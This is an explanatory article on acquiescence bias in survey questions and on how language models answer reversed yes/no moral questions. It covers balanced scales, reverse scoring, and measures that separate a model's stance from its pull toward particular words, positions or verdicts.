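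Their own twelve experiments found the opposite. Dutch readers rated texts using up to thirteen pairs of opposites, such as clear/unclear and personal/impersonal. For five pairs, readers were more likely to disagree with the negative word than to agree with the positive one, and no pair showed a general excess of agreement. The gap for personal/impersonal was 0.59 points on a roughly seven-point scale. The 10 percent average is therefore a poor guide to any particular question. People may acquiesce less when judging a text they have just read than when giving opinions about crime policy. Disagreeing that a text is "impersonal" is also weaker praise than agreeing that it is "personal".

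### How a balanced scale works

Researchers often measure an attitude by adding up answers to several statements. If agreement always raises the score, acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, raises it too. The classic remedy is to reverse half the statements, so that agreeing with those lowers the score.

The standard cautionary case is the F-scale (F for fascism), which Theodor Adorno and three colleagues published in *The Authoritarian Personality* in 1950. One of its statements was that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn. Every statement was worded so that agreeing with it raised a person's authoritarianism score. Researchers then found that people with less education had higher scores. Angus Campbell and colleagues showed in *The American Voter* (1960) that this was because less educated people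 were more prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content.

An example with two statements shows how balancing helps. Suppose two people both mildly disagree that obedience is the most important virtue. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), their view corresponds to a 3 on the original statement and a 5 on its reversal. The first person gives those answers, but the second adds one point to each. To score the reversed statement, the researcher subtracts the answer from 8.

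| | Original statement | Reversed statement | Reversed answer after scoring | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tendency to agree | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Adds one point to each answer | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The extra point raises one score and lowers the other, so it cancels out in the average. If both statements had been in the original direction, the second person would have scored 4 and looked more authoritarian. Adding more statements in that direction would not have helped, because each would have contained the same error. Averaging the two directions would also cancel a constant tendency to disagree, which *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found in English-language tests of language models.

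The cancellation is exact only if the pull toward agreement is equally strong on both statements and the scale leaves room for it. On a 7-point scale, someone whose honest answers are 1 and 7 can add a point to the first but not to the second. The answers become 2 and 7, which score 2 and 1 after the second is reversed, so the average is 1.5 instead of 1.

Balancing also can't show what an acquiescent person thinks. Averaging the two results of the crime experiment suggests that 51.4 percent blamed individuals. But if the 16.4 percent excess consisted of people who would have agreed with either statement, the average counts half of them as blaming individuals and half as blaming social conditions, although they may have no opinion. Researchers should therefore report the size of the gap alongside the average, as with tennis and soccer.

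Kalton and Schuman note that by the early 1980s the dominant view was that acquiescence mattered little in psychological testing, although Campbell's evidence suggested that surveys might be different. Surveys may differ partly because, as Strack and Schwarz point out, psychological testers combine many questions, whereas survey researchers often rely on one. When a survey has only one agree/disagree statement, nothing offsets acquiescence unless the researcher gives the reversed version to half the sample.

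### What reversed items cost

Some respondents miss the reversal. Suppose a person honestly answers 6 to the original statement on a seven-point scale, then overlooks the "not" in the reversed version and answers 6 again. Reverse scoring turns the second answer into a 2, so the average is 4, and someone with a clear opinion appears neutral. Enough mistakes like this will make real differences between people harder to detect.

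Replacing "not clear" with "unclear" or "confusing" makes the reversal harder to miss, but the new word may not be an exact opposite, as the Dutch experiments showed, and so may shift the answers. When the aim is to compare people, this shift is usually a smaller problem than misreading, because everyone sees the same words and a uniform shift doesn't change the differences between people.

Reversed items also tend to lower a scale's reliability, which researchers commonly judge by how strongly the answers to its items correlate. Part of this drop occurs because respondents misread the reversed items. The rest can wrongly suggest that the scale measures less well, because acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, inflates the correlations between items worded in the same direction.

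Suppose the attitude has a variance of 1, the tendency to agree varies independently with a variance of 0.25, and each answer has random error with a variance of 1. Two statements worded in the same direction share the attitude and the tendency to agree, so their correlation is (1 + 0.25)/2.25, or about 0.56. If one statement is reversed and reverse-scored, the tendency to agree raises one score and lowers the other, and the correlation falls to (1 − 0.25)/2.25, or about 0.33. The balanced pair looks less reliable, but its average correlates more strongly with the true attitude (0.82 compared with 0.76) because the tendency to agree cancels out.

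The same arithmetic can make one trait look like two. Factor analysis groups questions whose answers vary together, to find the traits behind them. In a scale with several statements in each direction, the correlations would be 0.56 between statements in the same direction and 0.33 between statements in opposite directions. A researcher could conclude that the scale measures two traits, such as self-respect and self-criticism, when the second factor reflects only the wording. In a 1985 simulation, Neal Schmitt and Daniel Stults found that misreading can also create a separate factor for reversed items, even when only 10 percent of respondents fail to notice the reversal.

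Reversed items are still usable despite these problems. Kamoen and colleagues obtained reliable answers with positive wording, negative wording and scales that named both opposites, and concluded that researchers can use all three. Reversed items also help researchers detect people who tick the same box all the way down a page, which they can't do when every item runs in the same direction.

Reversing some statements is most worthwhile when the groups in a study may differ in how readily they agree, as groups with different levels of education often do. If agreement always counts in the same direction, this tendency can produce a false difference between the groups, and a larger sample only makes that difference look more certain. Misreading reversed statements mostly adds noise and weakens real differences, but it can also distort a comparison if one group misreads more often. Short statements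 with plain opposites reduce misreading, and testing them beforehand can show which reversals people miss.

Researchers can also avoid statements by asking "Which is more to blame for crime, individuals or social conditions?" This gives respondents nothing to agree with, but one option has to come first. Krosnick finds that when the order of printed options affects the choice, earlier ones gain, while options read aloud usually do better near the end of the list. Researchers therefore need to balance the order of options across respondents, just as they balance the statements in agree/disagree questions.

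## Reversed value questions put to language models

People who answer both versions of a reversed question may remember their first answer and match the second to it, so survey researchers often give each version to a different group. A language model that receives the two versions in separate requests has no record of the first, so an evaluator can give it both and check directly whether its answers contradict each other.

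*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on moral questions worded in opposite ways. Its first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. Thirteen dilemmas were moral conflicts, such as whether to assist a suicide, and nine set a person's own interest against the group's, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). They either gave advice or answered as if they were participants in the study.

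### Inaction and the word "no"

In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and more often than people did. Psychologists call this preference *omission bias*. A single question can't distinguish it from a tendency to answer "no", because most such questions ask whether to act, so answering "no" means doing nothing.

Reversing the question separates the two. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem.

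| Respondent | "Do you leave the meeting to help?" | "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers to help | Yes | No |
| Prefers to do nothing | No | Yes |
| Says "no" whatever the question | No | No |

A respondent that always prefers to do nothing may be giving bad advice, but it gives the same advice under both wordings, whereas a respondent that says "no" to both questions contradicts itself.

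Cheung and colleagues looked for omission bias and a lean toward "no" in two further preregistered studies, with 474 and 491 human participants. The first reworded the dilemmas, and the second used everyday problems adapted from Reddit posts. The models showed both tendencies in each study. Most of the models leaned toward "no", but people did not.

For the Reddit problems, 404 Media reports an average gap between "yes" and "no" of 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. If the gap is the difference in how often a respondent favours the same course under the two wordings, the largest one can reverse a recommendation. For example, a model that says "yes" to leaving the meeting 26.3 percent of the time and "no" to staying 60 percent of the time recommends leaving in a minority of cases under one wording and a majority under the other. Chance probably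 doesn't explain the gaps, since Huang describes the contradictions as stable when the models answered repeatedly.

Some of the questions based on problems from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum may not have been exact opposites, however. 404 Media describes them as pairs of the form "Am I the asshole for doing X?" and "Am I the asshole if I don't do X?" A person can be blameless either way, so "no" to both is a coherent answer. This would explain the models' larger gap only if they judged conduct blameless much more often than people did. It would explain the lean toward "no" in the earlier study only if "no" to both was also a coherent answer to those questions.

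A model can have a large omission bias without this kind of inconsistency. 404 Media reports that in problems about helping others, people chose the altruistic course about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time on average when it required only carrying on as before. A model with that preference could still answer every reversed pair consistently.

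### Chatbot training as an explanation

Cheung and colleagues attribute both biases to *fine-tuning*, the further training that turns a general language model into a chatbot. Their fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: one with only the initial training on text, one with the usual chatbot training, and one, called Centaur, with further training on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

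Centaur is a more informative comparison than a model with only the initial training, because it shows that not all further training produces these biases. The latter continues text and may not treat the dilemma as a question to answer, in which case it wouldn't be expected to favor inaction. The comparison also covers a single model family and can't identify which part of chatbot training is responsible. The paper says only that the biases "likely" arise in that training.

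Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the training rewarded what the company and its users considered good behaviour for a chatbot. Such training could plausibly have produced the yes–no bias, because people who rate one reply at a time can't notice when two replies contradict each other. "No, don't leave the meeting" and "No, don't stay when your roommate needs you" can each sound sensible on their own.

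The lean toward "no" varies between chatbots. When Huang put dilemmas from the same materials to ten newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning leaned strongly toward "no", GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning showed almost no lean, and Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly toward "yes". Huang found no trend by release date, but a 2026 study by Parikh of questions ending in tags such as "isn't it?" reports one across model generations. The figures from Cheung and colleagues describe four models from 2024, so an evaluator can't use them to correct a current model's answers.

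### Questions with known answers

Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so researchers need a reversed pair of questions to detect a bias. With factual questions, they can also compare how often a model answers "yes" with how often "yes" is correct. *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* made this comparison for 16 open-weight models on two sets of questions about world knowledge, and found that the models often had a response bias. One aim was to find out whether people tend to say "yes" because of social pressure to agree or because they imitate the language they hear. Language models are a useful test case because they learn from text.

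Braun credits Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) with the first explicit test of acquiescence in language models, which also covered four other survey biases. They took survey questions, such as whether respondents think of themselves more as a sharer or a receiver of news, and made them leading by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you say" to invite a "yes" to the first option. The models' answers changed, but in no consistent direction. Braun objects that "yes" and "no" are ambiguous replies to a question that begins "wouldn't you". Tjuatja and colleagues also did not ask the reverse question, whether the model was more of a receiver than a sharer.

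Braun also cites *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* by Röttger and colleagues (2024), on evaluations of models' values and opinions, as earlier evidence that answers depend on the prompt. Braun's own study uses legal texts. It covers 7,595 questions from nine tasks in English, German and Polish, such as whether a contract clause caps liability or whether a sentence defines a term. Five models answered each question in five wordings. For the liability task, the wordings were:

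- a neutral choice between "Cap" and "Uncapped"
- "Does the clause specify a cap?"
- "Do you agree that the clause specifies a cap?"
- "Don't you agree that the clause specifies a cap?"
- "Do you disagree that the clause specifies a cap?"

Braun concludes that the models lean toward the word "no" in English, whether it means agreement or disagreement, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. This differs from a tendency to disagree, which would lead a model to say "no" when asked whether it agrees and "yes" when asked whether it disagrees.

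### Recounting the English answers

Braun's published counts do not support that conclusion as they stand. A consistent respondent says "no" to exactly one question in each reversed pair, so half of the answers should be "no" regardless of how many clauses have the property. The shares in the table are recalculated from Braun's counts for the plain yes/no question and the "disagree" question. Every model answered each of these questions 3,394 times in English.

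| Model | "No" to the plain question | "No" to the "disagree" question | "No" as a share of both | Share if the "disagree" labels are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,391 | 1,390 | 41% | 50% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2,088 | 734 | 42% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 996 | 1,605 | 38% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,131 | 269 | 35% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 2,145 | 1,476 | 53% | 60% |

Taking the labels as printed, four of the five models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o leans slightly toward "no". The "do you agree" question gives almost the same result as the plain one, with "no" making up 35 to 40 percent of the answers from those four models and 51 percent of GPT-4o's. In the table, the sum of the two "yes" rates ranges from 0.93 to 1.29 across the models. The average in human surveys is about 1.10, so most of these models resemble acquiescent people more than Braun's conclusion suggests. However,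 the prompts always printed "Yes" before "No", so a tendency to choose the first option could produce the same lean.

Braun reached the opposite conclusion by using the wrong comparison for the "disagree" question. Braun compared the 1,390 times Llama 3.1 8B answered "no" to that question with the 479 times it chose the second option ("Uncapped", for example) under the neutral wording, and reported an increase of 190 percent. But answering "no" when asked whether one disagrees that a clause has a cap means that it has one, so the matching neutral answer is the first option, which the model chose 2,915 times. The model therefore answered "no" less than half as often as its neutral answers implied, and the other four models also answered "no" less often than theirs implied.

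The neutral answers are a poor baseline. Exactly half of the 1,246 clauses in the liability task had a cap, but under the neutral wording Mistral answered "Cap" for all 1,246, Llama 3.1 8B for 1,241 and GPT-4o for 1,226. "Cap" was always the first option. Some of the extra "no" answers to the plain question may therefore have corrected the excess of "Cap" answers under the neutral wording. A reversed pair avoids this problem because it needs no neutral baseline.

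The "disagree" counts may be mislabeled. Braun describes inverting those answers, so that a "no" counts as a positive, but the positives in the paper's appendix equal the numbers labeled "yes" in its main table. If the table's labels are reversed, the last column above applies, and three models would lean toward "no", one would be even and one would lean toward "yes". That is closer to Braun's conclusion but still not a general pattern.

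The accuracy figures suggest that the printed labels are correct. On 84 clauses about soliciting customers, Braun scored GPT-4o as 95 percent accurate on the plain question but 5 percent accurate on the "disagree" version. Correct answers would produce this result if nobody had inverted them before scoring. If Braun did invert them, GPT-4o must have answered nearly every "disagree" question as though the word "disagree" were missing, which is possible but less likely. The evidence is mixed, because three of the models show the opposite pattern when identifying definitions, a task that supplies about two fifths of the English questions. Braun has published the individual responses, so another researcher could settle the matter by counting the "yes" and "no" answers.

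If the printed labels are correct, all five models also lean toward "yes" in Polish, answering "no" 30 to 49 percent of the time. In German, three lean toward "no" and two toward "yes". The questions are about legal texts, so the results can show a habit of favoring one answer, but not whether that habit is as strong in questions about values.

### Whom to save and whom to harm

Some value questions look like reversals of each other, but their answers need not be opposites. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan (2026) gave nine models two "protective" dilemmas and two "harmful" ones, for a total of 50,400 trials. In the protective dilemmas, the model decides who gets the only free seat in a car on a snowy night, or whom to rescue from the sea in a boat with room for one. In the harmful ones, it decides whom to throw out of an overloaded hot-air balloon, or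 whom to hit with a car that has no brakes. The people differ in one or two characteristics, such as age, gender or race.

The models' choices followed more consistent patterns when the task was to protect someone than when it was to harm someone. Models with downloadable weights had stronger preferences for marginalised groups and were more sensitive to personal characteristics in the harmful dilemmas. Closed models were more selective in the protective dilemmas and tended to favour mainstream groups.

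These differences don't necessarily show that a model's values change when the question is reversed, because each dilemma names three people and asks for one. A model that would rescue an 8-year-old first, a 35-year-old second and a 70-year-old last should name the 8-year-old when asked whom to save and the 70-year-old when asked whom to harm. It should never name the 35-year-old. Its answer about whom to save isn't enough to determine which of the other two it would harm.

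A weaker test is still possible with three people. Under any settled ranking, the same person can't be both the first choice to save and the first choice to harm, so a person's shares of the rescues and harms can't add up to more than 100 percent. If a model saved the child in 80 percent of trials and harmed the child in 40 percent, no settled ranking, or mixture of rankings, could produce both figures. If both shares were 40 percent, the answers could be consistent.

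Even that test would require the two situations to be otherwise alike, and they aren't. Someone who doesn't get a lift may have to walk home in the cold, whereas someone thrown from a balloon dies. Many people also think killing someone is worse than failing to rescue them, and may accept age as a reason in one case but not the other. Weight matters too, because the balloon is too heavy and throwing out an adult lightens it more than throwing out a child. A model's answers could reflect these differences without contradicting each other.

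A strict reversal would keep the boat, put two people in the water, and ask "Whom do you rescue?" and "Whom do you leave in the water?" With three people, the reversed question would have to ask which *two* to leave. Xu and colleagues' experiment is still useful evidence that preferences measured in rescue dilemmas may not carry over to dilemmas about causing harm, but it doesn't measure consistency under reversal.

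### Labels as a rival explanation

An evaluator also has to know how much the answers change when nothing is reversed before attributing a contradiction to the reversal. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier research in which models chose between two outcomes. Scimex's *Chatbots make inconsistent moral judgements* describes the dilemmas as ones a self-driving car might face, such as hitting pedestrians or swerving into a barrier and killing the car's occupants. Changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change which outcome a model chose.

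Oh and Demberg also found that the way earlier studies presented the options biased their results, and concluded that those studies' claims about models' moral judgments "cannot be upheld". This conclusion concerns what the experiments measured. A model could still have firm preferences about some dilemmas and be swayed by the labels only in close ones.

Brucks and Toubia (2025) varied order, labels and framing in one experiment. According to Huang's summary, they found that a prompt's layout alone can change the answers, and they recommend combining answers across several layouts. For reversed questions, a combined answer should be reported with a measure of how much the individual answers disagree. If a model contradicts itself on 12 percent of reversed pairs but changes its answer to 10 percent of questions when only the labels change, most of the apparent effect of reversal may come from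 a general sensitivity to the prompt. If relabelling changes only 1 percent of its answers, the reversal is a much more likely cause.

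## Separating a model's stance from its pull toward an answer

An evaluator has to vary the printed order and the answer labels along with the question to find out why a model contradicts itself on a reversed pair. Huang varied all three, using twenty moral dilemmas, nineteen of them copied word for word from Cheung and colleagues' materials. Each dilemma sets an action with better overall consequences against a moral rule, in cases such as assisted suicide, a ransom demand or the killing of a tyrant.

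The experiment covered ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Most ran with several amounts of reasoning before the answer, which gave 23 configurations. Huang sent them 1,353,104 requests, each in a fresh conversation, and asked for one of two answers in about nine in ten. Some models refused to discuss two veterinary dilemmas, so the main results use only the other eighteen dilemmas.

### Three tendencies behind one "no"

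Suppose a model answers "no" both when asked whether it approves of an action and when asked whether it opposes it. If both prompts end with "answer yes or no", the model could be favoring negative verdicts, the word "no", or the last option listed. Each of these habits would produce the same two answers, so telling them apart requires further changes to the prompt.

| Question | Answers offered | Always picks the last option | Always picks the word "no" | Always gives the negative verdict |
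|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve? | yes or no | no | no | no |
| Do you oppose? | yes or no | no | no | no |
| Do you approve? | no or yes | yes | no | no |
| Do you approve? | A for no, B for yes | B | no preference | A |

Asking the same question many times doesn't separate a model's stance from its pull toward an answer. In an earlier version of the experiment with fewer models, Huang found that the configurations that followed the format well gave the same answer on every repetition for 82 to 92 percent of prompts. Yet for 15 to 50 percent of the dilemmas, at least two equivalent wordings produced opposite majority answers. Consistent answers to a repeated question therefore show that a model is predictable under one wording, but they are little evidence about whether the answer reflects a view.

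### Stance as a sum, pull as a difference

Let p₊ be the probability that a model supports the action when asked "do you approve?", and p₋ the probability that it supports the action when asked "do you oppose?". Supporting the action means answering "yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose". Huang then defines a stance z and a pull b:

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Stance and pull both range from −1 to +1. A model that supports the action under both questions has p₊ = p₋ = 1, so its stance is +1 and its pull is 0. A model that answers "no" to both questions has p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1, so its stance is 0 and its pull is −1. The share of "yes" answers across the two questions is (1 + b)/2, where b is the pull, so it is one half when there is no pull.

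For the survey experiment on crime, the formulas give b = +0.164, the excess agreement calculated earlier, and z = +0.028, which means the population is almost evenly divided.

The calculation depends on pairing answers that mean the same thing. Suppose a model says "yes" 95 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of an action and 5 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes it. It supports the action 95 percent of the time under each question, so z = 0.90 and b = 0. An analyst who paired "yes" with "yes" would instead calculate a bias of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a stance of 0.95 + 0.05 − 1 = 0. Pairing by word swaps the two quantities, which makes models with stronger views look more biased.

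### Splitting the pull by printed order

With "yes" printed first, a pull toward the last option adds to any pull toward "no". With "no" printed first, the two work against each other. If w is the word pull and r is the position pull, with negative r meaning a pull toward the last option, then

b (yes first) = w + r

b (no first) = w − r

The average of the two contrasts is the word pull, and half their difference is the position pull.

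Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest pull of any configuration. Its contrast was −0.908 with "yes" first, so it answered "yes" less than 5 percent of the time across the two questions. With "no" first, the contrast works out to −0.484 from Huang's figures, or "yes" about 26 percent of the time. The word pull is (−0.908 − 0.484)/2 = −0.696, and the position pull is (−0.908 + 0.484)/2 = −0.212. Reversing only the printed order would have cut the size of the contrast by about half and still left a strong lean toward "no".

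Three decimals overstate the precision of this split, because many of Sonnet 4.5's answers were unusable when "no" came first, including 26 percent of its answers to "approve" and 44 percent of its answers to "oppose". Nearly all were usable when "yes" came first. If usable replies in place of the unusable ones would have differed from the rest, the true split is different.

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) applies a similar method in several languages. On average, it finds the same two tendencies, a bias toward "no" (−0.11) and a preference for the second-listed option (+0.05). The study halves the difference between the two wordings, so its −0.11 corresponds to about −0.22 in Huang's units. Every combination of model and language leaned toward "no" on plainly worded questions, but the strength varied by combination, so a figure measured in English may not apply to the same model in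 German.

In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, the measured lean changed sign in 19 of 48 cases when the wording included a negation. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in how a bare "yes" or "no" maps onto a full sentence. For example, "yes" in reply to "is the answer not truthful?" could mean that the answer is truthful or that it isn't. The preference for the second-listed option stayed about the same, so negated questions may work well enough for measuring position pull, although they measure word pull poorly.

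### Replacing "yes" and "no" with arbitrary labels

Balancing the printed order still leaves the word "no" tied to the negative verdict. Huang separated the two by telling the model to answer with a letter, such as "A" for yes or "B" for no. Combining two verbs, two letter assignments and two printed orders gives eight versions of each question.

Each answer scores +1 if it gives the affirmative verdict and −1 if it gives the negative one. Verdict attachment is the average score over the eight versions. A model that always gives the affirmative verdict has a verdict attachment of +1. A model that always prints "A" scores +1 in the four versions where A means yes and −1 in the four where it means no, so its verdict attachment is 0. A model with a firm stance also has a verdict attachment of 0, because supporting the action requires answering "yes" to "approve" and "no" to "oppose".

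Models can also be biased toward a letter. Sonnet 4.5 chose "B" about 70 percent of the time, whatever it stood for, and Claude Opus 5 without reasoning chose it about 66 percent of the time. If an evaluator used A and B instead of "yes" and "no" without also swapping what the letters mean, this bias would affect the results.

The table gives results for six models without reasoning. The contrast is the pull that an ordinary reversed pair would show when "yes" is printed first.

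| Model | Contrast, "yes" first | Position pull | Word pull | Verdict attachment (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.21 | −0.70 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.33 | −0.40 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.09 | −0.22 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.42 |

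Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 5 lean toward the word "no" but show no clear preference for the negative verdict. Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4-mini and Luna look nearly unbiased on the ordinary test but tend to give the affirmative verdict when letters replace the words. This tendency is the experiment's closest equivalent to acquiescence in people, because it means agreeing both that one approves of something and that one opposes it.

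In the earlier version of the paper, Huang concluded that verdict attachment was close to zero in every frontier model, but that panel included none of the three models with substantial attachment in the current version. The changed conclusion is a good reason not to assume that future models will fit one of the six current profiles.

Sonnet 5's attachment also depended on the labels. It was +0.25 with the digits 1 and 2, but −0.10 with plus and minus signs. Luna's was more consistent, ranging from +0.16 to +0.42 across five pairs of labels and three reasoning settings.

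### Opposing tendencies that cancel

Luna gives the affirmative answer about 49 percent of the time when it answers with the words "yes" and "no" and the printed order is balanced, but 71 percent of the time when it answers with letters. A likely explanation is that, with words, an attachment to the affirmative verdict and a pull toward the word "no" cancel each other. The measured word pull of −0.03 includes any attachment to the verdict, because "yes" always means yes. If that attachment contributes +0.42, the word itself contributes −0.45, a strong pull toward "no". This assumes that the two parts add together and that the attachment is as strong with words as with letters.

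Another part of the experiment offers a check, because Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with two complete questions about alternative actions, similar to asking whether to leave the meeting and then whether to stay. Luna's affirmative answers fell from 71 to 56 percent with the letters and from 49 to 36 percent with the words. These drops of 15 and 13 points are similar, as expected if the same attachment to the verdict affects both. Under the new questions, the cancellation was no longer complete, and the ordinary test showed a previously hidden lean toward "no".

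The explanation that Luna has a strong pull toward "no" fits the results with other labels less well. Luna showed almost no pull toward either word when the answers were the Chinese words for yes and no, and it leaned toward "I do" over "I do not". The pull would have to be specific to the English word "no", which is possible, since word pulls in other models also vary between languages.

On the new questions, Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell to +0.13, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to +0.28, so it may be zero. The +0.42 therefore applies only to Luna's answers to questions about approving and opposing. The word pulls of the two Claude models that Huang tested this way grew stronger instead, from −0.40 to −0.58 for Haiku 4.5 and from −0.70 to −0.85 for Sonnet 4.5. Neither way of reversing the question is more correct, so an evaluator who uses only one of them can't tell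 how much of the result is due to that choice.

### A graded scale for comparison

A pull toward an answer matters more when the model has no firm view, so Huang needed to measure the model's view without using yes/no answers. The models rated the acceptability of each action and, separately, of its alternative. The prompts used two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings ("acceptable", "right" and "should"), and both directions of the scale, so a high number meant approval in half the prompts and disapproval in the other half. Together these make 24 conditions.

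The graded stance θ is the average difference between the two ratings, on a scale from −1 to +1. For example, if a model rates the action 7 out of 10 and the alternative 4, that pair gives a θ of +0.3. A value near 0 means the model finds the two about equally acceptable.

These ratings were much more stable than the yes/no answers. With chance variation removed, θ for the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between conditions, depending on the configuration, while across dilemmas it ranged over at least 1.35 points of the two-point scale. The wording of the rating question accounted for about 45 percent of the variation between conditions, more than any other source, and the choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 scale caused very little.

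Stability alone doesn't show that a scale measures anything, because a useful scale also has to distinguish between dilemmas. Nemotron-3-Nano, a small model that Huang tested separately, rated nearly every dilemma close to the midpoint when it answered without reasoning. Its ratings were fairly stable across wordings, but only because they barely differed from one dilemma to another.

The scale also helps distinguish an unusual view from an artefact. Gemini 3 Flash rated the action in one dilemma, based on events in Rwanda, at +0.99, while the average for the frontier models was −0.67. Its ratings reversed when the scale was reversed, as they should, and it chose the same action in free text, so its disagreement with the other models reflects its stance. An evaluator who assumed that all well-made models share one ranking might have discarded the rating as an error.

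### Why close cases produce more contradictions

Huang relates the graded stance to the yes/no answers with one formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It equals one half at x = 0 and flattens as it approaches 0 or 1. The *susceptibility* m is the push from the wording, in the same units as θ. When m is negative, the model answers "do you approve?" as though the action were less acceptable than its ratings imply, and "do you oppose?" as though it were more acceptable. The *decisiveness* parameter s determines how quickly the answer changes as θ moves away from zero. When s is small, even a slight preference produces a near-certain answer.

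For Opus 5 without reasoning, the fitted values for word pull are m = −0.229 and s = 0.218. Two of its dilemmas show what the formula implies.

| | Firm view (θ = −0.89) | Near-tie (θ = +0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the action when asked "approve?" (p₊) | 0.6% | 28% |
| Supports the action when asked "oppose?" (p₋) | 4.6% | 76% |
| Stance z | −0.95 | +0.04 |
| Pull b | −0.04 | −0.48 |

The wording pushes the model equally hard in both columns. In the dilemma with θ = −0.89, the model's stance is so far from neutral that the push hardly matters. In the near-tie, the same push makes the model oppose the action under one question and support it under the other.

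A set of clear-cut dilemmas can therefore make a susceptible model look robust. If every dilemma resembled those in the left-hand column, an evaluator would measure a pull of −0.04 and might conclude that wording did not affect Opus 5, when the result would show only that the questions were easy for it.

Gemini 3 Flash may be a real example. Its measured word pull is −0.06, but only three of its eighteen dilemmas were close to a tie. Its fitted values, m = −0.058 and s = 0.049, imply a pull of about −0.53 at an exact tie, slightly larger than the −0.50 that the formula gives for Haiku 4.5. The estimate is very uncertain with so few close cases, and the interval for m/s reaches zero, so this set of dilemmas can't show whether Gemini 3 Flash resists the wording. GPT-5.4-mini's small word pull is better evidence, because seventeen of its eighteen dilemmas were near-ties.

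A very strong pull can hide the stance in the same way. By the definitions of z and b, their sizes can't add up to more than 1 for any dilemma. When Sonnet 4.5's pull averaged −0.91, its measured stance could average no more than 0.09 in size, although its ratings of the dilemmas ran from −0.95 to +0.67. Balancing "approve" and "oppose" cancels the average pull, but it can't recover how firmly the model holds a view when nearly every answer is "no". The yes/no answers preserved the ranking of the dilemmas better. Sonnet 4.5's yes/no stance, averaged over both printed orders, still had a correlation of 0.81 with its ratings.

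Decisiveness has more to do with how a model turns its view into an answer than with sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters its choice of words. Huang tested this with Nemotron and a small Qwen model, whose answer probabilities can be inspected. The randomness in their sampled answers matched a temperature of about 1, as expected. Allowing them to reason roughly halved s, even though the temperature setting stayed the same.

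### Predicting and correcting the pull

The formula can make predictions about dilemmas that a model hasn't answered. Huang took the values fitted to Haiku 4.5, collected the model's ratings of ten new dilemmas, and recorded predictions before looking at any of its yes/no answers. The predicted word pull was −0.44, compared with −0.49 observed, and the predicted position pull was −0.37, compared with −0.32 observed.

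These are close, but a simpler method did about as well. It assumes that the new dilemmas have the same average pulls as the old ones, and it predicts −0.40 for word pull, which is worse, and −0.33 for position pull, which is better. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. All ten new dilemmas were near-ties, so the test couldn't check the formula's most useful prediction, that the same model will show a much smaller pull on questions that are easy for it.

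If the formula is right, the log-odds of p₊ and p₋ (the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement) differ by 2m/s for every dilemma, so an evaluator could in principle remove the pull from all of them by subtracting a constant. But the correction may not carry over to other material. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, removed most response bias from twelve open-weight models with a simple correction, but found that corrections based on answer probabilities depended heavily on the model, the dataset and the format of the prompt. In Huang's test, the ratio m/s for word pull was almost the same on the new dilemmas, but the ratio for position pull changed from −0.91 to −0.68.

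*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current reasoning models can still have extreme preferences for "yes" or "no" on questions of logic, and that the direction depends on the model. Each model would therefore need its own correction. Correction also can't recover information from a model that gives the same answer every time, because its answers don't vary with the question.

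### What reasoning changed

Reasoning substantially reduced the pulls in some Claude models. With a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.5's word pull shrank from −0.70 to −0.15 and its position pull from −0.21 to −0.07. Opus 5 had almost no pull of either kind at its maximum reasoning setting. At Sonnet 4.6's maximum setting, its position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its word pull remained at about −0.16.

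The GPT models changed differently. Reasoning at the low setting raised GPT-5.4-mini's word pull toward "yes" from +0.01 to +0.18, and at the high setting it was still +0.10. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.23 at the high setting. The questions therefore still need to be balanced when reasoning is on.

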